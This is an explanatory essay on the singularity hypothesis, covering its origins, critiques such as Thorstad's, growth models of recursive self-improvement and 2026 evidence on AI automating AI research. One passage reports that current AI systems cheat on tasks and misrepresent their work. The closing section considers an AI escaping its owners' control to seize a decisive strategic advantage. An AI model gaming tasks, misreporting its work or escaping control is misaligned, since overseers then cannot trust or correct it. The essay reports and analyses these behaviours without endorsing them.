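# The singularity hypothesis and the push for artificial superintelligence: the claims, the critiques from technology ethics, and the replies

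## What the singularity hypothesis claims and who took it up

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it causes a sharp break in human history. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then improve the next ones. If this sharply accelerates AI progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. People who accept the hypothesis expect the resulting machines to be far more intelligent than humans. AI companies have since made superintelligence a stated aim, and technology ethicists have attacked the project as an ideology, a religion or a cult.

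### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late colleague about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam reports a single conversation, does not make clear which of the two men used the word, and does not mention thinking machines. Later writers have nevertheless made much of the passage. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, credits von Neumann with a forecast.

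In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies a step that Good left unstated. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. Its successor can do the same. The argument does not establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

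Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) includes this condition when quoting Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers ends his quotation before it. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

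Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers close enough to make the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He also described a horizon past which existing models of the world stop working, so that nobody can say much beforehand about what lies beyond it. Vinge acknowledged a way he could be wrong: if single neurons compute far more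 than most researchers believed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the runaway might never start.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the subject to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He bases his argument on long exponential trends in computing, which he generalises into a "law of accelerating returns". He expects the singularity around 2045. In his version, people merge with their technology and so escape disease and ageing.

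Academic philosophy came late to all this. Chalmers complained that the discussion had gone on mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops, and he set out the argument as premises that an opponent would have to deny one by one:

1. There will be AI of at least human level (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
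3. If there is that, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers supports the opening premise with an argument from brain emulation: the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. The paper drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers (2012) replied to them in *The singularity*.

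The generous time limits matter because bolder predictions have a poor record. Good's deadline was the end of the twentieth century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the subject, predicted 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete. Both dates passed without a singularity, though Vinge's range runs until 2030. The failed predictions are evidence against the extrapolations behind them, but not against Chalmers's version, which allows centuries.

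Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded the argument into a book about the dangers of advanced AI. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. In a critical essay also titled *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) summarizes Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI may threaten human existence, so governments should regulate its development heavily and perhaps restrict it to a few approved researchers.

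### The hypothesis in three parts

Because so many authors have used the word "singularity", it has picked up several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which technology changes so fast that the consequences are unpredictable, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a third, moderate sense, which refers to the intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, AI alignment researchers now seldom use the term. The confusion over its meaning is probably part of the reason.

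The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), using a three-part definition from a 2012 essay collection. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Eden, who co-edited the collection, later listed the parts as superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The difference is small because, as Eden explains, the earlier definition took superintelligence as implied.

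Authors have proposed different quantities for the singularity hypothesis, including computing power per dollar, economic output and the density of energy flow. Thorstad, like Good, means the general intelligence of artificial agents. This presupposes that people and machines can be placed on a single scale, which Chalmers and Thorstad both grant only for the sake of argument. Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

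Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and people dispute them. Chalmers uses a similar concept, human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers suggests a margin at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. The singularity hypothesis requires superintelligence, so if AI reached AGI and advanced no further, there would be no singularity in this sense.

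In the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues distinguish this machine scenario from a second one, in which enhanced humans become the superior minds. Mixing the two causes much confusion, because writers usually present the machine version as a threat and the human version as salvation.

**Accelerating growth.** If *I* is intelligence, exponential growth means d*I*/d*t* = *kI*. Each year adds more than the last, but the percentage rate stays at *k*. Thorstad points out that this can be quite slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises. The simplest case is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². Its solution, *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *kI*₀*t*), reaches infinity at the finite time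 *t* = 1/(*kI*₀). In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Chalmers also describes a simpler route to the same accelerating growth, the speed explosion, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. If human-level machines design the computers they run on and need two years of work to double their speed, the next doubling takes one year of calendar time, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, their speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers concedes that physics rules this out, but machines could still far surpass people if the process stopped only at the physical limits.

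The growth also has to last. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model which projected that the human population would grow hyperbolically and become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that world population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

**The discontinuity.** The hypothesis requires growth to continue until it changes who or what directs human affairs. In the hopeful scenarios, people upload their minds and live on in digital form, while in the bad ones, machines can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Vinge's horizon is a different kind of break because it concerns what people can foresee and leaves open who is in charge. Someone can also reject the discontinuity but accept the rest of the hypothesis. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the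 arrival of superintelligence above earlier steps in cosmic evolution.

### Prediction, judgement, project

The singularity hypothesis is a prediction. It is often accompanied by a judgement that a singularity would be good or bad, and by the project of building one, but people can accept one of these without the others. Vinge made the prediction with some confidence and thought the world after a singularity might be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities. Good made the prediction and urged the project. Bostrom takes the prospect seriously and wants tight control over the work. An investor may fund the project without any opinion about an intelligence explosion, because machines that merely matched people would be profitable enough.

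So an argument against one of the three often doesn't refute the others. A company may do harm in trying to reach superintelligence even if growth in machine intelligence stalls. And continued growth wouldn't by itself show whether anyone should pursue superintelligence.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, observes that most authors ask whether the first superintelligence will be friendly or hostile, which assumes that the outcome depends on correct programming. In his thought experiment, the programming works and the machines serve competing firms in an unregulated market, but people and the biosphere could still fare very badly.

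### The movements and the institutions

Eight movements adopted the idea or developed around related ones. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Extropianism, an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism, took shape in California in the late 1980s around life extension and open-ended growth. Singularitarians expect a singularity and work to bring about a good one. An extropian coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, and it later came to mean an activist. Cosmism began with Russian thinkers who hoped to conquer death and settle space. Modern cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.

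Rationalism here means a community that formed around Yudkowsky's online writings and tries to train better reasoning. It has little to do with the older philosophical school. Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The initials of these seven movements form the acronym TESCREAL, which two of their critics coined. The eighth, effective accelerationism (e/acc), is more recent and holds that people should develop AI as fast as possible.

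Some of the contacts between these circles are documented. Over two weeks in September 1998, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the singularity on the extropians' email list. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen of the messages. Two years later Yudkowsky and others started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to hasten a benevolent superintelligence, but within eight months he began to worry that intelligence does not bring benevolence, and he turned to how to make AI safe. The institute ran workshops and took part in academic conferences. Chalmers says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to think further about the subject.

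The link from there to today's AI companies is real but limited. Thorstad writes that the hypothesis influenced discussions of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) at several research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and he includes Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in the same list. His claim concerns the influence of ideas and does not show that the institute funded, staffed or planned any company. He documents more fully how the hypothesis, through effective altruism, helped move donations from global health and development towards preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI.

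Donors who moved their money in this way were betting on a growth process that nobody has observed. Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating, or would each gain be harder to achieve than the last? If it did keep accelerating, would the first superintelligence, or whoever owned it, gain supremacy over everyone else? Should anyone try to speed it up? Is belief in this process a forecast that evidence can refute, or is it closer to a creed?

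## Whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument that technological progress makes further progress faster. An evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to make the next, so in Kurzweil's view each stage arrives sooner than the one before. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off, but he expects another technology to take over when the first levels off. For example, computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil plots the computing power that a thousand dollars buys across all five as one continuous curve. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

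The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), objects that exponential trends end. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is central to Kurzweil's evidence, and nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom. Kurzweil expects each technology to level off and a new one to take over, but four such changes in about a century don't guarantee that a successor will always arrive in time.

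### From more intelligence to better design

The argument from recursive self-improvement holds that progress accelerates because the system being improved also does the improving, so the argument does not need an unbroken trend. Chalmers's version is the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. At exactly 10 percent per generation, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. The thesis leaves open how long each generation takes to build, and therefore how many years this growth would take.

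Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad finds this much too weak because it relies on a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics don't deny that progress can speed up further progress at that stage. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, when many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem fair, and they leave the thesis as a conjecture about how research works.

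Bostrom splits the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort that one more unit of intelligence costs. Intelligence *I* then grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = optimization power / recalcitrance

As a system gets better it contributes more of the effort itself, so optimization power rises. In Bostrom's explosive case recalcitrance also falls, as 1/*I*, which means that improvement gets easier the more intelligent the system becomes. Suppose that outside researchers make a constant effort, enough by itself to double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Suppose too that the machine begins by contributing as much as they do, and that its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. With *I* = 1 at the start,

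d*I*/d*t* = *cI*(1 + *I*), where *c* = (ln 2)/18 per month

This equation yields the 18-month path to infinity that Thorstad cites from Bostrom. Almost all of the growth falls in the last few days.

The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and nothing else changes, growth is exponential, and a thousandfold gain takes more than thirteen years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, growth becomes closer to linear over time, and the same gain takes over two thousand years.

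Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls comes from the history of computing. He supposes that capacity doubled about every 18 months, through Moore's law and better software, with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained Moore's law by adding ever more labour and capital. Intelligence also did not double whenever hardware capacity did. Bostrom further suggests that engineers could simplify an emulated brain, that a system could absorb the whole Library of Congress, and that a single software insight might be enough. Thorstad grants that the first two could bring quick gains but sees no reason why those gains would last. He says the third suggestion merely restates the hope that Bostrom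 is trying to support.

The 1960 population model made a similar projection from much firmer data. It projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.

### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who predict explosive growth, because such growth is unusual and rarely lasts. Their claim therefore starts with a low probability, and it isn't enough to show that physics allows it. How low that probability should be is harder to settle, because economists can get explosive growth from fairly ordinary models once they let machines do the research. Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived conditions for it in 2017. The unusual premise is that research effort can grow as fast as the technology it improves, so evidence for or against an explosion has to bear on that premise.

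Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it is inherent in the problem. The one advantage he grants them is that, unlike people, they don't struggle to master a growing stock of knowledge.

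A single part that resists improvement can hold back the whole. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to nothing and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar case for AI development. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose computing requirements add up, so that total efficiency *A* obeys 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, and AI helps to improve only *A*₂. Total efficiency climbs quickly and then stalls near *A*₁, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A low ceiling has the same effect, since code that already runs at 50 percent of the possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency. Such bottlenecks rule out Bostrom's curve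 to infinity but allow a large temporary acceleration.

The clearest physical limits are in chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Recent defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore rely mainly on improvements in software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use better software in its own research almost at once, but must wait years for factories to produce better hardware. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Software still needs data centres, and local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 such projects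 in the first three months of 2026.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that large increases in computing power have so far produced much smaller gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially over time while performance grew only linearly. The number of transistors in leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

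But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. The Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, is already logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and the length of the tasks a machine can finish is now a candidate. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023, but by 2026 they completed tasks that take human experts hours to days. There is no special reason to treat either scale as the scale of intelligence. The growth argument depends on how much extra research an improvement makes possible, and how much further improvement that research yields. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of this loop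 is the same on either scale.

### A model with diminishing returns

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, reply to critics such as Thorstad. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis, which depends on the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, from a weak one, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. If growth stopped after a hundredfold gain, the strong version would be false, but the weak one could still be true.

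This reply is sensible for someone whose interest is safety, but it concedes a lot. Most proponents of the singularity hypothesis have included sustained acceleration in it, and the weak version does not require any. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using evidence on machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

Models of this type descend from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs for a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019: by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training needed to match it 700-fold. Let *R* be research effort. Then

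growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ gives the return to extra effort at a given moment. It is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β gives the speed at which ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

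growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.41 every time *A* doubles, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three years and five months, because the series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … adds up to about 3.4. The table sets λ at 1 and varies β.

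| β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | Infinite within 3.4 times the first doubling |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.89 | Infinite within about 9 times the first doubling |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | A straight line, with an ever lower percentage rate |

This model already assumes diminishing returns, so evidence that they exist doesn't settle whether AI would keep accelerating. That depends on how large they are. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an increase of about 3-million-fold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 over the same period, which implies a β of only about 0.2. With λ = 1, the ratio λ/β is about 5, far above the threshold. Chip progress did not accelerate explosively because the number of chip researchers did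 not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. If it had, research effort would have risen 3-million-fold, when an 18-fold rise was enough to keep the pace steady.

The dispute depends on whether research effort would grow in proportion to the number of AI systems. A thousand copies of one system share the same training and blind spots, and may well pursue the same bad idea. In the model, this overlap lowers λ. With β = 0.5, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.5 is enough to reduce the explosion to steady exponential growth. A defender can reply that copies can work on different problems in parallel, and that a company can copy its best AI system, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. Nobody has run an experiment large enough to settle this.

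Chan and colleagues call the ratio the returns to research effort. They cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if it stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The ratio would have to stay in that range through very large efficiency gains, especially if it is near the lower end. In the model above, with λ = 1, a tenfold increase in pace requires software about 130 times as efficient if the ratio is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if it is 1.2. Ceilings and bottlenecks could take effect well before software improved that much.

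Even a ratio above 1 would not carry growth to infinity. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth equations do not show how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Growth can be faster than exponential while that time keeps shrinking, but probably not once it can shrink no further. In the worked example, if the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes three months and the twentieth twelve hours. Chan and colleagues report that a single frontier training run can currently take three months or more. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model after its initial training or by making training more efficient, though it's unclear how much time either could save. Ord concludes that a vertical asymptote is somewhat less likely than the equations suggest.

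### With a fixed supply of chips

The simple model also assumes that AI researchers need computing power only to run themselves. In practice, researchers find out what works by training models. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and about 10 percent for final training runs.

Suppose research effort is labour^*a* × experiments^(1−*a*), where *a* is the weight of labour. If the number of experiments cannot grow, the growth rate of *A* becomes *c* · *A*^(*a*λ−β), and acceleration requires *a*λ/β to exceed 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5 as before, and *a* = ½, growth is steadily exponential rather than explosive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and if companies spend efficiently, labour's share of the cost is a rough guide to *a*. With *a* =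 ⅓, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last. If experiments and labour are strict complements, so that neither can replace the other at all, additional AI researchers add nothing once there are no more experiments for them to run.

Even with a fixed stock of chips, researchers can run more experiments as software becomes more efficient, because each experiment of a given kind needs less computation. This helps only if small experiments show what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small-scale results can mislead, but researchers can already extrapolate some of them from very small scales, and better methods may follow. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes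 in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, whom both later joined, call those findings inconclusive.

The historical estimates of *A* have a related weakness. Researchers cannot observe software progress directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of this progress helps mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, with *T* for training compute. If *T* stops growing, better algorithms raise *C* only until *A* reaches *T*, after which *C* stays at *T*². The past record of software progress comes from a period when training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so it may be a poor guide to what software would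 do alone.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from which of their own attempts succeed. This method also suits much of AI research, because a system can quickly test whether a change helped. It suits biology less well, because laboratory experiments are slow and their results are noisy.

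The stock of chips can also grow. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips help make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model. It can sustain an acceleration there even if the software loop cannot, but they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

### The evidence from 2026

Until recently all of this was theory, because AI systems contributed little to AI research. They now contribute more, and people say that recursive self-improvement has begun, but they mean different things by it. In a METR note (2026) about their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of its authors report that some people use the phrase for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its own improvement, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs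 no people. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "full" recursive self-improvement means systems that can fully build their own successors. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. The growth argument requires this kind of acceleration.

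AI is doing a growing share of AI research and development. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues, who collect several of these figures, add that current systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's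 debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

None of this measures the speed of progress. When Anthropic published the index in September, it also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two results are consistent, because if 26 percent of the working time vanished and the rest of the work took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. More automation can bring a much bigger speed-up later, since the last tasks left to automate limit the pace of the whole.

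Cunningham and colleagues attempt to calculate how close AI development is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research, which plays the same part as λ/β. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both appear to have tripled yearly, so the answer is about 1.
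- The response of capability to software efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and get about 6.5.
- The response of research effort to capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

The product exceeds 1 only if the unknown quantity exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

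Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimate a fourfold benefit from using Claude, which over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and even that estimate gives less than 15 percent per point. They add that the gain per point is probably rising.

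This is the best public attempt at the calculation, but its margin is thin. Everything else equal, the threshold depends on how fast software efficiency grows, and published estimates differ widely. One estimate by Ho, which covers every stage of development and not only the initial training, has efficiency rising tenfold a year. That lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for initial training at the largest scale, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18 percent. The researchers who made the calculation call its calibration very loose, and two of them say in the METR note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

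Stronger evidence came in November. METR had spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to interviews and to test scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's version of the ECI as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Overall, it judged that progress on well-defined tasks had been roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and it attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

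These findings supersede Anthropic's September statement, partly because METR could include newer models. The system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' own estimate that AI made them about twelve times as productive, because it came from informal polls on Slack and because a person who works faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

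Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make the work harder to verify, but said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR noted that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

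Even if the twofold figure is right, it doesn't establish a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. Anything that makes research more productive can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A company that gives all its staff capable AI assistants may double its pace once and then continue at the new pace. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone can see an acceleration. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising when computing power and staff do not, and public data can't yet show that. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several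 times during the study.

Forecasters still reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's numbers that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from this group, part of the AI Futures Project, had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate for November, the median is February 2027, but adding a lower estimate for May 2026 makes the date later. A forecast that moves this much on one heavily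 censored report is fragile, and the group partly admits this by saying that they published quickly and may have made errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50 percent likely.

These forecasts also concern a narrower ability than the singularity hypothesis does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could get rapidly better at writing and optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement or long contact with the physical world. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, although an advanced narrow system might discover methods that help more widely. METR's doubling comes from an index of easily verified tasks.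 Nobody has measured a comparable acceleration in general intelligence, which is what Good and Chalmers expected to explode.

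## Whether the first superintelligence would bring supremacy

Building the first superintelligence would not necessarily let the developer, or the machine, impose its will on the rest of the world. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online analysis of the idea, traces the exact term to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

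The holder of supremacy could be a state, a company or the AI itself. A state has an army and a territory, but some of its rivals have nuclear weapons. A company may own the best models, but it operates under a government that can regulate it or seize its data centres. An AI system would have to escape its owners' control or get them to hand control over. Because these obstacles differ, an argument about one kind of holder may fail for another.

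### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's argument depends on how fast the takeoff is, how far ahead the leading project is, and whether that project can turn its lead into power. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer.

Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the runner-up starts, and for half a year nobody else has anything comparable. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the runner-up is almost as capable as the leader throughout, and several other projects probably are too. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his argument for this view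 among his most controversial and doubts that it works. The argument relies partly on his disputed claim that recalcitrance falls.

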